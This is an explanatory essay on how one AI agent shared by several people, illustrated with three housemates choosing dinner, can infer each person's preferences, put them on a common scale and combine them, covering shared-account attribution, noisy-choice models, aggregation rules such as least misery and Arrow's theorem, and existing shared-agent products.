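# Aggregating the inferred preferences of several people who share one AI agent

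## What a shared agent must decide

A shared agent is one AI system that acts for several people whose wishes may conflict. It might be a household assistant that orders groceries, a group-text bot that picks a restaurant, or a workplace agent that decides which of a team's jobs to start on. Its users are the people whose interests count in its choice. The agent often has to choose for all of them at once, usually without a vote, based on what it has inferred about each person from past behaviour, stray remarks and the habits of similar people. Combining those estimates into one choice for the group is a problem of preference aggregation, which economists and political theorists have studied mainly for ballots that people filled in themselves.

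For example, three housemates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share an agent that is about to order one dinner for all of them. Nobody has asked them what they want tonight. Based on what it has seen since they moved in, the agent has given each option a utility for each person, which is a number (here out of 10) for how good that option is for them.

| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 1 |
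| Ben | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 19 | 16 | 15 |

The three rows together make up a preference profile, the list of all users' preferences over the same options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one choice or ranking. One of the simplest is to add up each column, which here picks Thai. Ana and Ben get a dinner they like, but Chloe gets one she rates at 2 when the agent could have ordered one she rates at 10. Whether Thai is the right order depends on whether the numbers are accurate and whether adding them up is a decent way to treat three people. More data can help with the first question but much less with the second.

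### From behaviour to dinner

The agent handles each dinner order in six steps. It observes behaviour, attributes each behaviour to a person, estimates each person's utilities, combines the estimates, acts, and then observes the reaction, which becomes evidence for the next dinner. Each step can fail in its own way. In later steps, the agent usually can't detect earlier failures, because it combines an incorrect utility estimate of 8 in the same way as a correct one.

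The agent has only partial evidence of people's preferences. It sees what goes through the household account but misses the lunches Ben buys near work. It also sees people choose only from what was available. If the sushi place stops delivering at nine and Chloe gets home at nine-thirty, her record will look like that of someone who doesn't much care for sushi.

The agent must then attribute each piece of behaviour to the user who produced it, which is difficult when housemates share logins and speakers. Suppose Ben's score of 8 for Thai rests mostly on orders that Ana placed from his phone, and his real score is 4. Correcting it lowers the Thai total from 19 to 15, below pizza's 16, so the household should be having pizza.

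To infer utilities from orders, the agent needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's utilities produce the behaviour the agent sees. A simple one is that people order what they like best, so frequent orders indicate high utility. This assumption fails when Ana orders Thai because she has a voucher, or when Chloe orders it to keep the peace. The prediction error is the difference between a person's true preference and the agent's estimate of it. More data reduces the error caused by having too few observations, but not the error caused by a bad choice model. If Chloe keeps ordering Thai to keep the peace, the agent becomes more confident in its wrong estimate of her preference.

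Combining people's preferences can go wrong even when every inferred score is accurate. The rule for combining them may ignore how strongly people feel, or let the same person lose every week. It may also add scores that aren't on a common scale, as when Ana's 9 means mild pleasure and Chloe's 5 means something stronger.

When the agent acts, it may do more than its users allowed, such as paying without asking, and a curry can't be cancelled once it is on its way. Finally, the agent has to interpret the reaction, and small errors here can become a household routine that no one chose. Suppose Chloe eats half of her curry and says nothing. An agent that takes silence for contentment will raise her score for Thai, order Thai again, and treat any further silence as more evidence that she likes it. It will also learn nothing about pizza, because it never orders any.

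### Ballots that nobody cast

A voiced preference is one that a person has stated for the choice at hand through a vote, a rating or a request, as when Chloe types "sushi tonight, please" into the house chat. An inferred preference is an estimate of what a person wants, based on behaviour, remarks or data about similar people, when the person has not stated it for the choice at hand. If Chloe told everyone last month that sushi is her favourite food, that is good evidence, but the agent still has to guess whether she wants it for dinner on a day when she had sushi for lunch.

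The agent could ask people what they want instead of inferring it, but asking interrupts them. Most people will put up with a message about dinner but not one about every item on the shopping list, which is presumably why they wanted an agent. Any shared agent worth having therefore has to do some guessing, which makes its position different from that of an official counting votes in three ways.

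A shared agent works from ballots it has estimated. An election official may miscount, but voters mark their own ballots, whereas the agent inferred Ana's 9 for Thai. Any theorem about an aggregation rule therefore holds for the estimated preferences, and holds for people's actual preferences only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. In the dinner example, Thai leads pizza by 3 points, which is less than the error that a single borrowed phone caused above.

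An election also gives each voter one ballot, whereas the evidence here varies from person to person in amount and quality. The agent might have two hundred observations of Ana and nine of Chloe, who moved in recently. If it knows nothing useful about Chloe and fills in 5 for every option, the sums are 22 for Thai, 16 for pizza and 10 for sushi. Leaving her out gives 17, 11 and 5, with the same order and the same gaps, so she has no influence on the choice even though the sum gives her the same weight as the others.

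Finally, people may not know that the agent is treating their choices as votes. When Chloe orders sushi on a Friday, she thinks she is just buying her dinner. She doesn't know that her order will also influence later dinners, so she can't correct what the agent infers from it or make allowance for Ben. Axios' *AI moves into family life* reports that newer home systems can infer household patterns and adapt to individual family members. In it, Daniel Zhang of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence observes that one person's decision to use such a device affects everyone in the household. The agent may even gather evidence about people who never signed up. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes the worry that Muse, Meta's personal agent, could build up a memory of its users' friends and relatives. The agent does benefit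 when people don't know they are voting, because they have no reason to vote dishonestly. Once Chloe works out that Friday's order affects Tuesday's dinner, her orders become slightly less reliable evidence of what she wants.

### The weighted sum, and who sets the weights

Most of the options open to the agent fit one general form. Write *a* for an action, ûᵢ(*a*) for the agent's estimate of how good that action is for user *i*, and wᵢ for a weight, zero or more, that says how much user *i* counts. Among the actions its users permit, the agent picks the one with the highest total

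W(*a*) = w₁û₁(*a*) + w₂û₂(*a*) + … + wₙûₙ(*a*).

The agent may choose only permitted actions, which must stay within the budget, obey the law, and avoid anything the users have told it never to do. If Ana had a nut allergy, it would belong among these restrictions too. If the allergy were entered as a low utility for Ana instead, Ben and Chloe could outweigh it if they wanted satay enough.

With equal weights, the formula gives the column sums, and Thai wins. If Ana and Ben keep a weight of 1 and Chloe gets a weight of *c*, Thai scores 17 + 2*c*, pizza 11 + 5*c* and sushi 5 + 10*c*. Thai wins when *c* is below 1.5, and sushi wins when it is above. Tonight's dinner therefore depends on whether Chloe should count for more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others. She might deserve the extra weight because it's her birthday, because she has eaten other people's favourites for a month, or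 because she is paying. The plainest reason against it is that three housemates ought to count equally.

The order history doesn't show which of these reasons is a good one. The agent could know exactly how much each person likes every dish in the city and still not know what *c* should be. The choice of weights is therefore a value judgement that the developer, the housemates or the agent has to make. The agent could learn the weights from how the household already settles its arguments, but the decision to copy the household is also a value judgement. If the household settles arguments in favour of whoever is loudest, the agent will do the same.

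An agent can weight people unequally even if its developer never sets weights. If it does whatever the person speaking to it wants, it gives that person a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. The scale of the utilities can also act as a weight. Multiplying all of Chloe's utilities by 1.5 has exactly the same effect on the total as giving her a weight of 1.5, so a developer who decides how to convert behaviour into numbers out of 10 is partly deciding how much each person counts.

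No weights can make pizza win outright in this example. A mixture of five parts Thai to three parts sushi averages 6 for Ana, 6.5 for Ben and 5 for Chloe, while pizza scores 6, 5 and 5. The mixture is at least as good as pizza for each of them, so Thai or sushi must score at least as high as pizza whatever the weights. (Pizza can tie if Ben's weight is zero and the other two are weighted equally.) Yet pizza is the only dinner that nobody rates below 5, and many households would readily order it. Someone who thinks pizza is the right answer wants a different aggregation rule, such as one that prioritizes whoever comes off worst, and people disagree about which rule is fair. They might also reasonably reply that the mixture takes several dinners and tonight's choice is only one. Over eight dinners, five Thai and three sushi would leave Ben better off than eight pizzas and nobody worse off.

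### The shared agents on offer

Companies already sell agents of this kind, built on language models that developers have trained mostly to serve one user at a time. An early large-scale attempt was group chat in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began piloting in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025, and started extending to logged-in users worldwide a week later. A user could add up to 20 people. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested several uses, including finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes, which is nearly the housemates' problem. But ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats and formed no new memories from them. It had to work with what people wrote or uploaded there, so Chloe's months of sushi orders would not have affected its suggestions unless somebody mentioned them.

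Since July 9, 2026, nobody has been able to create or join a new ChatGPT group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, while members elsewhere can keep writing in them for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging enabled. OpenAI says it made the change to simplify the product and is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative.

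*The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced on September 17, 2026 that Google Labs was opening CC, until then a personal briefing tool, to groups, beginning with families and households. Up to six people can share one CC, which has its own Google account and sees only what each member passes on to it. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that CC draws up weekly meal plans, remembers details such as favourite restaurants over time, and asks for any details it needs to complete a task. It does not submit forms or payments by itself. For the housemates, CC might propose the Thai order, but one of them would have to pay. *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* (Blake, 2026) noted that CC answers only members of the group and takes no outside action without permission. For now, Google offers it only to adults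 in the United States, as an experiment with a waitlist.

Amazon's Alexa+ reaches far more homes because it now comes free with a Prime membership. At its Japanese launch on October 28, 2026, an Amazon manager contrasted it with AI products made for individuals and said that everyone in the home should be able to use it. In a demonstration transcribed in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), another presenter asked Alexa+ to book a table for four at her own favourite restaurant. This ordinary request gives the speaker a weight of 1 and her three companions a weight of 0 in the choice of restaurant.

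Smaller firms put their agents in the messaging apps families already use. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, lists four family services: Fambot, Ohai, Ollie and Orbits. Fambot gathers school notices, sports schedules, calendars and meal plans into an evening summary of the next day, while Orbits can shop, make bookings and order services for the household. Ollie joins a couple's group text as a third member and helps with meals and groceries, according to *How Ollie Became a Member of the Family Group Chat*, a blog post from Linq, which is a vendor and so not a neutral source.

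Sharing is more explicit at work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presented an agent for the messaging platform Slack. A single Claude serves everyone in a channel, remembers what it reads there and, if administrators allow it, raises matters unprompted. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single player" by comparison. Anthropic still offers Claude Tag to business customers in December 2026. Slack followed in August with Slack Code, which puts coding agents from several companies into channels where a whole team can watch and steer them, according to *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026). OpenAI's workspace agents, which colleagues can share across a team, have been generally available since May 22, 2026.

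Claude Tag logs what it has done and who requested each task, but the log doesn't show what the other people in the channel would have wanted. Anthropic's product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, says that Claude brings up what matters to the whole channel and not only to the person who asked, which is a loose statement about how to weight people's preferences. Neither Anthropic's announcement of Claude Tag nor OpenAI's announcement of group chats explains what the agent does when two people in the same conversation want different things.

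## Inferring what each person wants and putting it on one scale

In a Slack channel or a group text, every message carries its sender's name, so the agent can easily tell who said what. Much of the data a household agent could learn from has no name attached, such as a film played on the living-room television or a grocery order from a login that three people use. A shared login may not even reveal how many people use it. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who share accounts for language models such as ChatGPT, and about a fifth of them didn't know how many people used the account. One interviewee, after seeing a co-user do it, had started opening prompts with a line of self-introduction so that the answers would suit them too, but few people will do this with a television.

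### Separating the people behind one account

Most research on attribution uses data on films and television, where the records are long. The methods rely on people in the same home having different tastes or watching at different times.

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, used only ratings. They described each film by a short list of numbers and assumed that a person's rating is a weighted sum of those numbers, plus a constant and some noise. The weights represent the person's taste. If two people with different tastes rated films on one account, two sets of weights will fit the ratings much better than one. Their main algorithm splits the films into two groups at random and fits a set of weights to each group. It then moves each film to the group whose weights predict its rating better, and repeats the fitting and moving.

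To test this, they merged the ratings of 272 real two-person households and counted how many films the algorithm assigned to the right person. In 41% of the households, it did better than chance could plausibly explain. With 300 artificial pairs of Netflix users the figure was 88%, so strangers seem easier to separate than people who live together, although it also helped that each Netflix user had rated at least 500 films. The method fails when both people like the same things, but mixing up their ratings then does little harm to the estimate of either person's taste.

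A shared agent would have more trouble matching each set of preferences to the right person. The algorithm can find that one of two people loves romances, but it can't tell whether that person is Ana or Ben. It also has to estimate how many people use an account. Of 54,390 heavily used Netflix accounts, a standard statistical criterion classified 17,558 as shared, while a stricter test classified only 4,072 as shared.

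Other systems use the time of day to tell viewers apart. *User identification for enhancing IP-TV recommendation* (Wang and He, 2016) uses a month of logs from a Shanghai television provider, which recorded what each set-top box played and when. The method divides the day into slots, provisionally treats the viewing in each slot as one person's, and merges slots with similar viewing. For example, it assigns cartoons after school to one viewer and history series in the morning and afternoon to another. The precision of the recommendations rose from about 1% to about 17%, and the best results came when the method found roughly 2.5 viewers per account. Wang and He take this figure to reflect the real number of people per account, but they tested only the recommendations and didn't check who was watching.

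Time slots also assume that one person watches at a time, but families often watch together. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations*. They instead trained a neural network to learn a few "roles" per account and how much each programme should count towards each role. On smart-TV logs, the household's next video was among the network's top 20 suggestions 88% of the time, against 35% for a time-slot method. Most of that gain came from modelling the order of viewing, since a plain sequence model with no roles reached 83%. The number of roles hardly mattered. On the same measure, the better of their two networks scored slightly higher with a single role for the whole household than with three or four. Sun and colleagues got most of their best results with three or four roles and took this to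 suggest that the roles match family members, but the single-role result makes that evidence weak.

Such questions are hard to settle because few systems record which member did what, as Jing, Lian and Wang (2025) point out in *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*. In their simulations, adding shared accounts also made recommendations for people with their own accounts between 11% and 40% less accurate. For example, if a father watches science fiction and his son watches cartoons on one account, a recommender may infer that science-fiction fans like cartoons. So an agent that fills the gaps in Chloe's record with the habits of similar people could pick up errors from households it has never served.

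Attributing one household member's action to another distorts both people's records. Suppose Ana chose Thai for eight of her last ten dinners and Ben chose it for two of his. If Ana placed four of her Thai orders from Ben's phone, the log shows Ana choosing Thai four times out of six and Ben six times out of fourteen. Their true rates of 80% and 20% become 67% and 43%, so the agent underestimates how much their preferences conflict.

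### From a choice to a utility

Once the agent knows whose order it is looking at, it has to turn the order into a utility. A common way to do this is the noisy-choice model, also known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality. It sets the probability that a person picks option *a* at

P(*a*) = exp(βu(*a*)) / Σ exp(βu(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every option *b* on offer. Here u is the person's utility for an option, and β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero means completely random choice, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option. Take Chloe's utilities from the dinner table, which were 2 for Thai, 5 for pizza and 10 for sushi. With a β of 0.3, the model has her ordering sushi 76% of the time, pizza 17% and Thai 7%.

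According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), several independent sets of axioms lead to this formula. The formula assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available, which is often false. If a second Thai restaurant opens, it will probably take most of its orders from the first one, but under the formula the existing Thai, pizza and sushi restaurants would all lose the same proportion of their orders.

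To see how the agent learns, suppose Chloe has just moved in, and the agent gives a 50% chance that she has the tastes above and a 50% chance that she has Ben's (8 for Thai, 5 for pizza, 4 for sushi). She orders Thai, which a person with the first set of tastes does 7% of the time and a person with Ben's does 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the first set falls from 50% to 7/(7 + 59), or about 11%. Her estimated utility for Thai, averaged over the two possibilities, rises from 5 to 7.4. One order changes the estimate this much because the agent assumes that she chooses fairly reliably. With a β of 0.1, the same order would have lowered the probability only from 50% to 35%.

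The formula also shows why an agent can't skip attribution and learn from the household's pooled choices. Suppose β is 1, Chloe prefers sushi to Thai by 8 points, and Ana and Ben each prefer Thai by 2. Chloe practically always picks sushi and the others pick it about 12% of the time, so 41% of the pooled choices are for sushi. The pooled figure is also 41% in a household where all three people prefer Thai by about 0.35 of a point. Total utility favours sushi in the first household and Thai in the second, but their pooled choices are the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that when users are of different types and the data don't show who made each comparison, no algorithm can learn which options have the highest average utility.

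### What misleads the model

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random. When Chloe orders the wrong dish for no particular reason, her errors average out over enough orders, but errors with a regular cause, like the Thai she orders to keep the peace, do not average out.

An agent can mistake habit for preference. If Ana orders Thai three times as often as pizza, she may like it more, or she may like both equally and order Thai more often because it's at the top of her app. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives a version of the formula that multiplies exp(βu) by a baseline probability for each option, which could stand for habit. But a three-to-one baseline with equal utilities predicts the same orders as a real preference with no habit, so the agent could only tell the two apart by seeing what Ana does when something breaks her routine.

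People also choose without knowing all the facts, or give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a choice model that allows for both. Its simulated diners walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. They may wrongly believe that a closed noodle shop is open, and they discount delayed rewards, dividing the value of one *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures their impatience. A diner like this can set out for the vegetarian café but go into a doughnut shop on the way, because the doughnut is now close and the café is still some distance off. A diner who foresees this temptation takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program uses the diners' paths to estimate their tastes, beliefs and impatience together.

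In one experiment, the same diner ate three times, twice at the doughnut shop and once at the café after taking the longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so this is not a clear majority. The diner was also invented, so there was no true preference to check against. Still, about half of these people did not pick the doughnut shop, which would be odd if people simply took the most frequent choice to be the favourite.

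With a richer choice model, more explanations fit the same behaviour. In another of their experiments, people who didn't know what the diner knew attributed the odd routes to false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than to temptation. An agent that allows for all of these explanations will often have to remain uncertain or ask the person.

When people know that others can see their chats, politeness distorts the evidence of what they want. Of the 36 people whom Song and colleagues interviewed, 30 admitted looking at other people's chats in the shared account. Interviewees responded to the risk of being seen by softening their wording, avoiding personal questions, deleting chats or opening a separate free account for private matters. An agent that learns from the remaining chats will get a rather tidied-up picture of each person.

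Deference affects choices made on behalf of a group. In thirteen studies, *How consumers make unilateral decisions in joint consumption* (Wang, 2022) found that when nobody knew anyone else's preferences, people choosing for themselves and others were less likely to pick their own favourite than people choosing only for themselves. They were also no more likely to pick their second favourite, so an agent can't correct for the effect by assuming that what Ana ordered for the house is her second choice. The lunches she buys for herself would be better evidence, if the agent could see them.

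If the agent suspects that someone is deferring to the others, it can include deference in its choice model. For example, if there was an even chance that Chloe would order Thai for the others' sake, whatever she liked herself, her first order would lower the probability that she is a sushi lover from 50% to 40%, rather than to 11% as in the earlier update.

### Silence is not indifference

Often the agent will have only a remark like "anywhere is fine" to go on, or no reply at all. *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (Korde and Langlois, 2021) describes research by Peggy Liu and Kate Min on this exchange. The person asking usually wants to hear a preference, but the person answering usually withholds theirs to seem easygoing.

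*You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies in which people who heard "I have no preference" often concluded that the speaker had one and was hiding it. They guessed that the hidden preference differed from their own, chose something they liked less, and enjoyed it less. An agent could make the mistake of entering a 5 for every dish, or of inventing an objection that Chloe doesn't have.

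A better approach is to treat the remark as behaviour with its own choice model, which estimates how likely Chloe is to say "anything's fine" if she doesn't mind and how likely she is to say it if she dreads another curry. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the remark should raise the agent's confidence that she doesn't mind from 50% to only about 57%. Treating the remark as proof of indifference amounts to setting the second probability to zero. Silence is even weaker evidence, since Chloe may not have seen the message.

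### The missing common scale

Even if the agent's model predicts each housemate's orders perfectly, the agent still can't add up their utilities, because β and u appear in the noisy-choice formula only as the product βu. If the agent triples Chloe's utilities and divides her β by three, from 0.3 to 0.1, the model still predicts that she orders sushi 76% of the time, pizza 17% and Thai 7%, but the sums of the housemates' utilities change.

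| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe, with β = 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chloe, with β = 0.1 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Sum with Chloe's first row | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| Sum with Chloe's second row | 23 | 26 | 35 |

The winner changes from Thai to sushi, and no number of further orders could show which of Chloe's rows is right. (A limit of 10 would rule out a score of 30, but the designer imposed that limit, and it amounts to one of the repairs discussed below.) *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* adds that no set of axioms fixes β either. Behaviour reveals neither the unit of the scale nor its zero point. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that the alternatives affect choice probabilities in this family of models only through differences in utility, so adding 10 to all of Chloe's scores would leave her predicted orders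 unchanged. It would also leave the ranking of the options by total score unchanged, but it would matter to a rule based on who is worst off.

If the agent assumes the same β for everyone, it can mistake consistent choices for strong preferences. Chloe may consistently order sushi because she loves it, or because she reads menus carefully and Ben doesn't. If she orders while tired, and her real β is half the one the agent assumes, the agent will estimate her preferences between dishes to be half as strong as they are, which in effect halves her weight.

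Experimenters can avoid inferring preferences and scaling them by supplying the utilities themselves. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to choose a drink for two guests and showed them each guest's utility for every drink, already on one scale. An agent that learns preferences from what people order has to put them on one scale itself.

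### Rescaling everyone by the same rule

The usual fixes rescale each person's utilities before adding them. Equal-range scaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Equal-variance scaling subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation, so everyone's utilities are equally spread out. Equal-total scaling divides each person's utilities by their sum, as if everyone had the same number of points to hand out.

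All three repairs undo the tripling, and Thai wins under each of them for the housemates. Thai wins each time mostly because Ana and Chloe are exact opposites, with scores that add up to 11 for every dish. Once a repair gives the two of them equal or nearly equal weight, their scores cancel out and Ben's scores determine the choice.

However, the repairs can easily give different results. Suppose one guest, Dev, scores Thai at 10 and both pizza and sushi at 0. Another guest, Ella, scores pizza at 10, sushi at 5 and Thai at 0.

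| Sum after rescaling | Thai | Pizza | Sushi | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Thai and pizza tie |
| Equal variance | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.71 | Pizza |
| Equal total | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Thai |

Equal range assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so someone who barely cares about food gets the same say as someone who cares a lot. The result also depends on which options are listed. If the agent adds a dish that Ella detests, her range stretches and she loses influence over the choice between Thai and pizza, even if nobody would order the new dish.

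Scaling everyone's scores to equal variance assumes that the options as a whole matter equally to everyone. It uses every score, not only the two extremes, so it treats Dev and Ella differently. Dev's scores are all at the ends of the range, so they have a larger standard deviation than Ella's and shrink more. This method also depends on which options are listed, so adding three more pizza places would change how much Dev and Ella each count.

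Rescaling each person's scores to add up to 1 requires knowing where zero is on their scale, which behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose Chloe's scores are 2, 5 and 10, with Thai lowest and sushi highest. After rescaling, sushi leads Thai by 0.47. Adding 10 to each original score changes none of her predicted orders, but it reduces the rescaled lead to 0.17.

Rescaling a person's values doesn't change how that person ranks outcomes, but it can change how much the person counts when several people's values are added together. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with policies for heart transplantation, describes a person's values by weights on the features of an outcome. It sometimes scales the weights to add up to 1 and sometimes scales the list of weights to a geometric length of 1. For example, someone who cares only about price has weights of 1 and 0, and someone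 who cares equally about price and taste has weights of ½ and ½. Both lists add up to 1, but the second has a length of only 0.71, so scaling to equal length would multiply the second person's weights by about 1.4 and leave the first person's unchanged.

### Whether anyone can compare utilities between people

More data on Dev and Ella would not show which repair is right. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether and how different people's utilities can be compared. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes them and develops a theory of common units. It counts utilities as comparable when a common unit, possibly money, measures all of them, and shows that choosing a unit fixes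 each person's utilities up to an added constant.

For the housemates, the unit could be minutes of waiting. If Chloe would wait 40 extra minutes for sushi instead of Thai, and Ana would wait 20 extra minutes for Thai instead of sushi, then Chloe's preference is twice as strong in minutes. But perhaps Chloe has a free evening and Ana has an early shift. Someone has to decide whether a minute should count the same for both. Using money as the unit raises the same question when one housemate earns three times as much as another.

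The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out its conditions. Each person's preferences over gambles must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and so must the group's. The group must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and it must treat its members symmetrically. The group's utility must then be the sum of the individual utilities, up to a change of unit and zero point. *The Sign Estimator* describes these axioms as widely accepted. Without the symmetry condition, however, the theorem gives only a weighted sum, and treating Ana and Chloe symmetrically means little until their utilities are on a common scale, which the theorem doesn't provide.

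Harsanyi thought people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, doubted that much about welfare follows from the theorem. He argued that a utility that represents someone's choices among gambles need not measure how well off that person is. If Chloe avoids gambles, the curve of her utility may reflect her caution rather than how much each dinner is worth to her.

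In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compared ways of rescaling preferences and argued for equal variance, because it most plausibly gives each person an equal say. They acknowledge that different starting assumptions would favour other methods. Their argument is about fairness, so it doesn't require knowing how strongly Chloe feels compared with the others. But if dinner really does matter more to her than to them, she still gets only an equal say. A designer who would rather not put preferences on one scale can ignore strength of feeling and use only each person's ranking.

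Sen also pointed out, in work from 1970, that comparisons between people can be partial. People may agree that one person's loss is bigger than another's gain without agreeing on how much bigger. An agent can sometimes act on a partial comparison. In the dinner example, sushi overtakes Thai only if Chloe's scores should be multiplied by more than 1.5. If the agent has good reason to put the right factor between 0.7 and 1.4, Thai wins across that whole range, and the agent can order it. If the factor could be anything from 1 to 1.8, Thai still beats pizza, but the agent can't rank Thai against sushi and should ask the housemates.

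## Rules for combining preferences, and how people judge them

An agent that has scored three dishes for each of three housemates still has to combine the nine scores into one order, and sensible rules for doing this can give different results. Most of the evidence on how people react to these rules comes from research on group recommenders, systems that recommend one item or list to several people who will use it together, such as a film for a family or a restaurant for friends.

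### Six rules and one dinner

Researchers mostly compare the same six rules. As before, Ana, Ben and Chloe score Thai 9, 8 and 2, pizza 6, 5 and 5, and sushi 1, 4 and 10.

| Rule | How it chooses | The housemates' dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The highest average score | Thai (6.3, against 5.3 for pizza and 5.0 for sushi) |
| Least misery | The option whose lowest score is highest | Pizza (5, against 2 for Thai and 1 for sushi) |
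| Most pleasure | The option with the highest single score | Sushi (10, against 9 for Thai and 6 for pizza) |
| Approval | The option that most people score above a threshold | Thai if the threshold is 6, pizza if it is 4 |
| Majority | The option that is most people's favourite | Thai (two of three) |
| Turn-taking | People pick in turn, and the order of the picks becomes the group's ranking | Thai if Ana or Ben picks first, sushi if Chloe does |

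Averaging people's scores picks the same option as adding them up, as long as everyone has a score for every option. Gains to some people can make up for a loss to someone else. If ordering Thai instead of pizza loses Chloe 3 points but gains Ana and Ben 3 each, the agent orders Thai.

Least misery assumes that a group is only as satisfied as its least satisfied member. It spares Chloe the curry, but it would also choose a dish that all three people rate 5 over one that two rate 10 and the third rates 4. The rule becomes more restrictive as groups grow. If each person independently has a 10% chance of hating a given dish, the chance that nobody hates it is 73% in a group of three but only 28% in a group of twelve.

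The most pleasure rule works well when people have similar tastes, since a dish that delights one person will probably suit the rest. But for the housemates, it picks a dinner that Ana rates at 1. The approval rule depends heavily on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Under turn-taking, one person decides tonight's dinner alone, so any fairness must come from later dinners.

The rules also differ in how much the agent must know about how people's scores compare. Majority and turn-taking use only each person's ranking, so it doesn't matter whether Chloe's 10 means more than Ana's 9. Averaging requires the scores to share a unit. Least misery and most pleasure compare one person's score with another's, so the zero points must match too.

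For example, Chloe's orders are equally consistent with tripled scores of 6, 15 and 30. The lowest score for each dish would then be 6 for Thai, 5 for pizza and 1 for sushi, so an agent using least misery would order Thai. Thai is Chloe's least favourite dish, so by scaling her scores too high, the agent would fail someone who chose the rule to protect her.

### A gym, a film site and some imaginary viewers

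MusicFX, which Joseph McCarthy and Theodore Anagnost described in 1998, chose the music in a company gym. Members rated 91 genres from −2 to 2. For each genre, the system added 2 to the rating of each member present, squared the results and summed them. It then picked at random among the top genres, favouring those with higher totals. Squaring gives extra weight to strong liking. With the housemates' scores, it gives totals of 149 for Thai, 117 for sushi and 86 for pizza, so pizza drops from second place to last.

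PolyLens, a 2001 extension of the film site MovieLens, used least misery instead. Its designers expected small groups, in which one unhappy person could spoil the evening. A group member who dislikes a film also has to sit through two hours of it, whereas a gym member who dislikes a song can wait for the next one.

In television studies published in 2004, Judith Masthoff showed participants the ratings that three imaginary viewers had given to a set of programmes, and asked which programmes the group should watch. Participants cared about fairness and avoiding misery, and their choices resembled averaging, least misery, or averaging after removing anything that someone hated. In a second experiment, participants judged programme lists that different rules had produced. Multiplying the ratings did best. It was the only rule whose list every participant expected to satisfy all three viewers.

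Multiplying the scores penalises very low ones while still counting the others. The housemates' products are 150 for pizza, 144 for Thai and 40 for sushi, so pizza narrowly wins. The agent wouldn't need to know Chloe's unit, since tripling her scores triples every product and leaves the order unchanged. But it would need to know her zero point. Adding 10 to each of her scores changes the products to 450 for pizza, 864 for Thai and 80 for sushi, so Thai would win.

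### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that take people's rankings of three or more options and return a ranking for the group. He wanted such a rule to have four properties:

- It gives a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers Thai to pizza, the group ranking puts Thai above pizza.
- The group's order of Thai and pizza depends only on how each person orders those two, so nobody's opinion of sushi can affect it.
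- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule has all four. For example, majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks Thai above pizza above sushi, Ben ranks pizza above sushi above Thai, and Chloe ranks sushi above Thai above pizza. Thai then beats pizza by two votes to one, pizza beats sushi, and sushi beats Thai, so the votes give no ranking.

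The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. An agent with utilities on a common scale can add them up or use least misery, and both rules satisfy the natural counterparts of all four conditions. With addition, for example, Thai's total of 19 beats pizza's 16 regardless of how anyone rates sushi.

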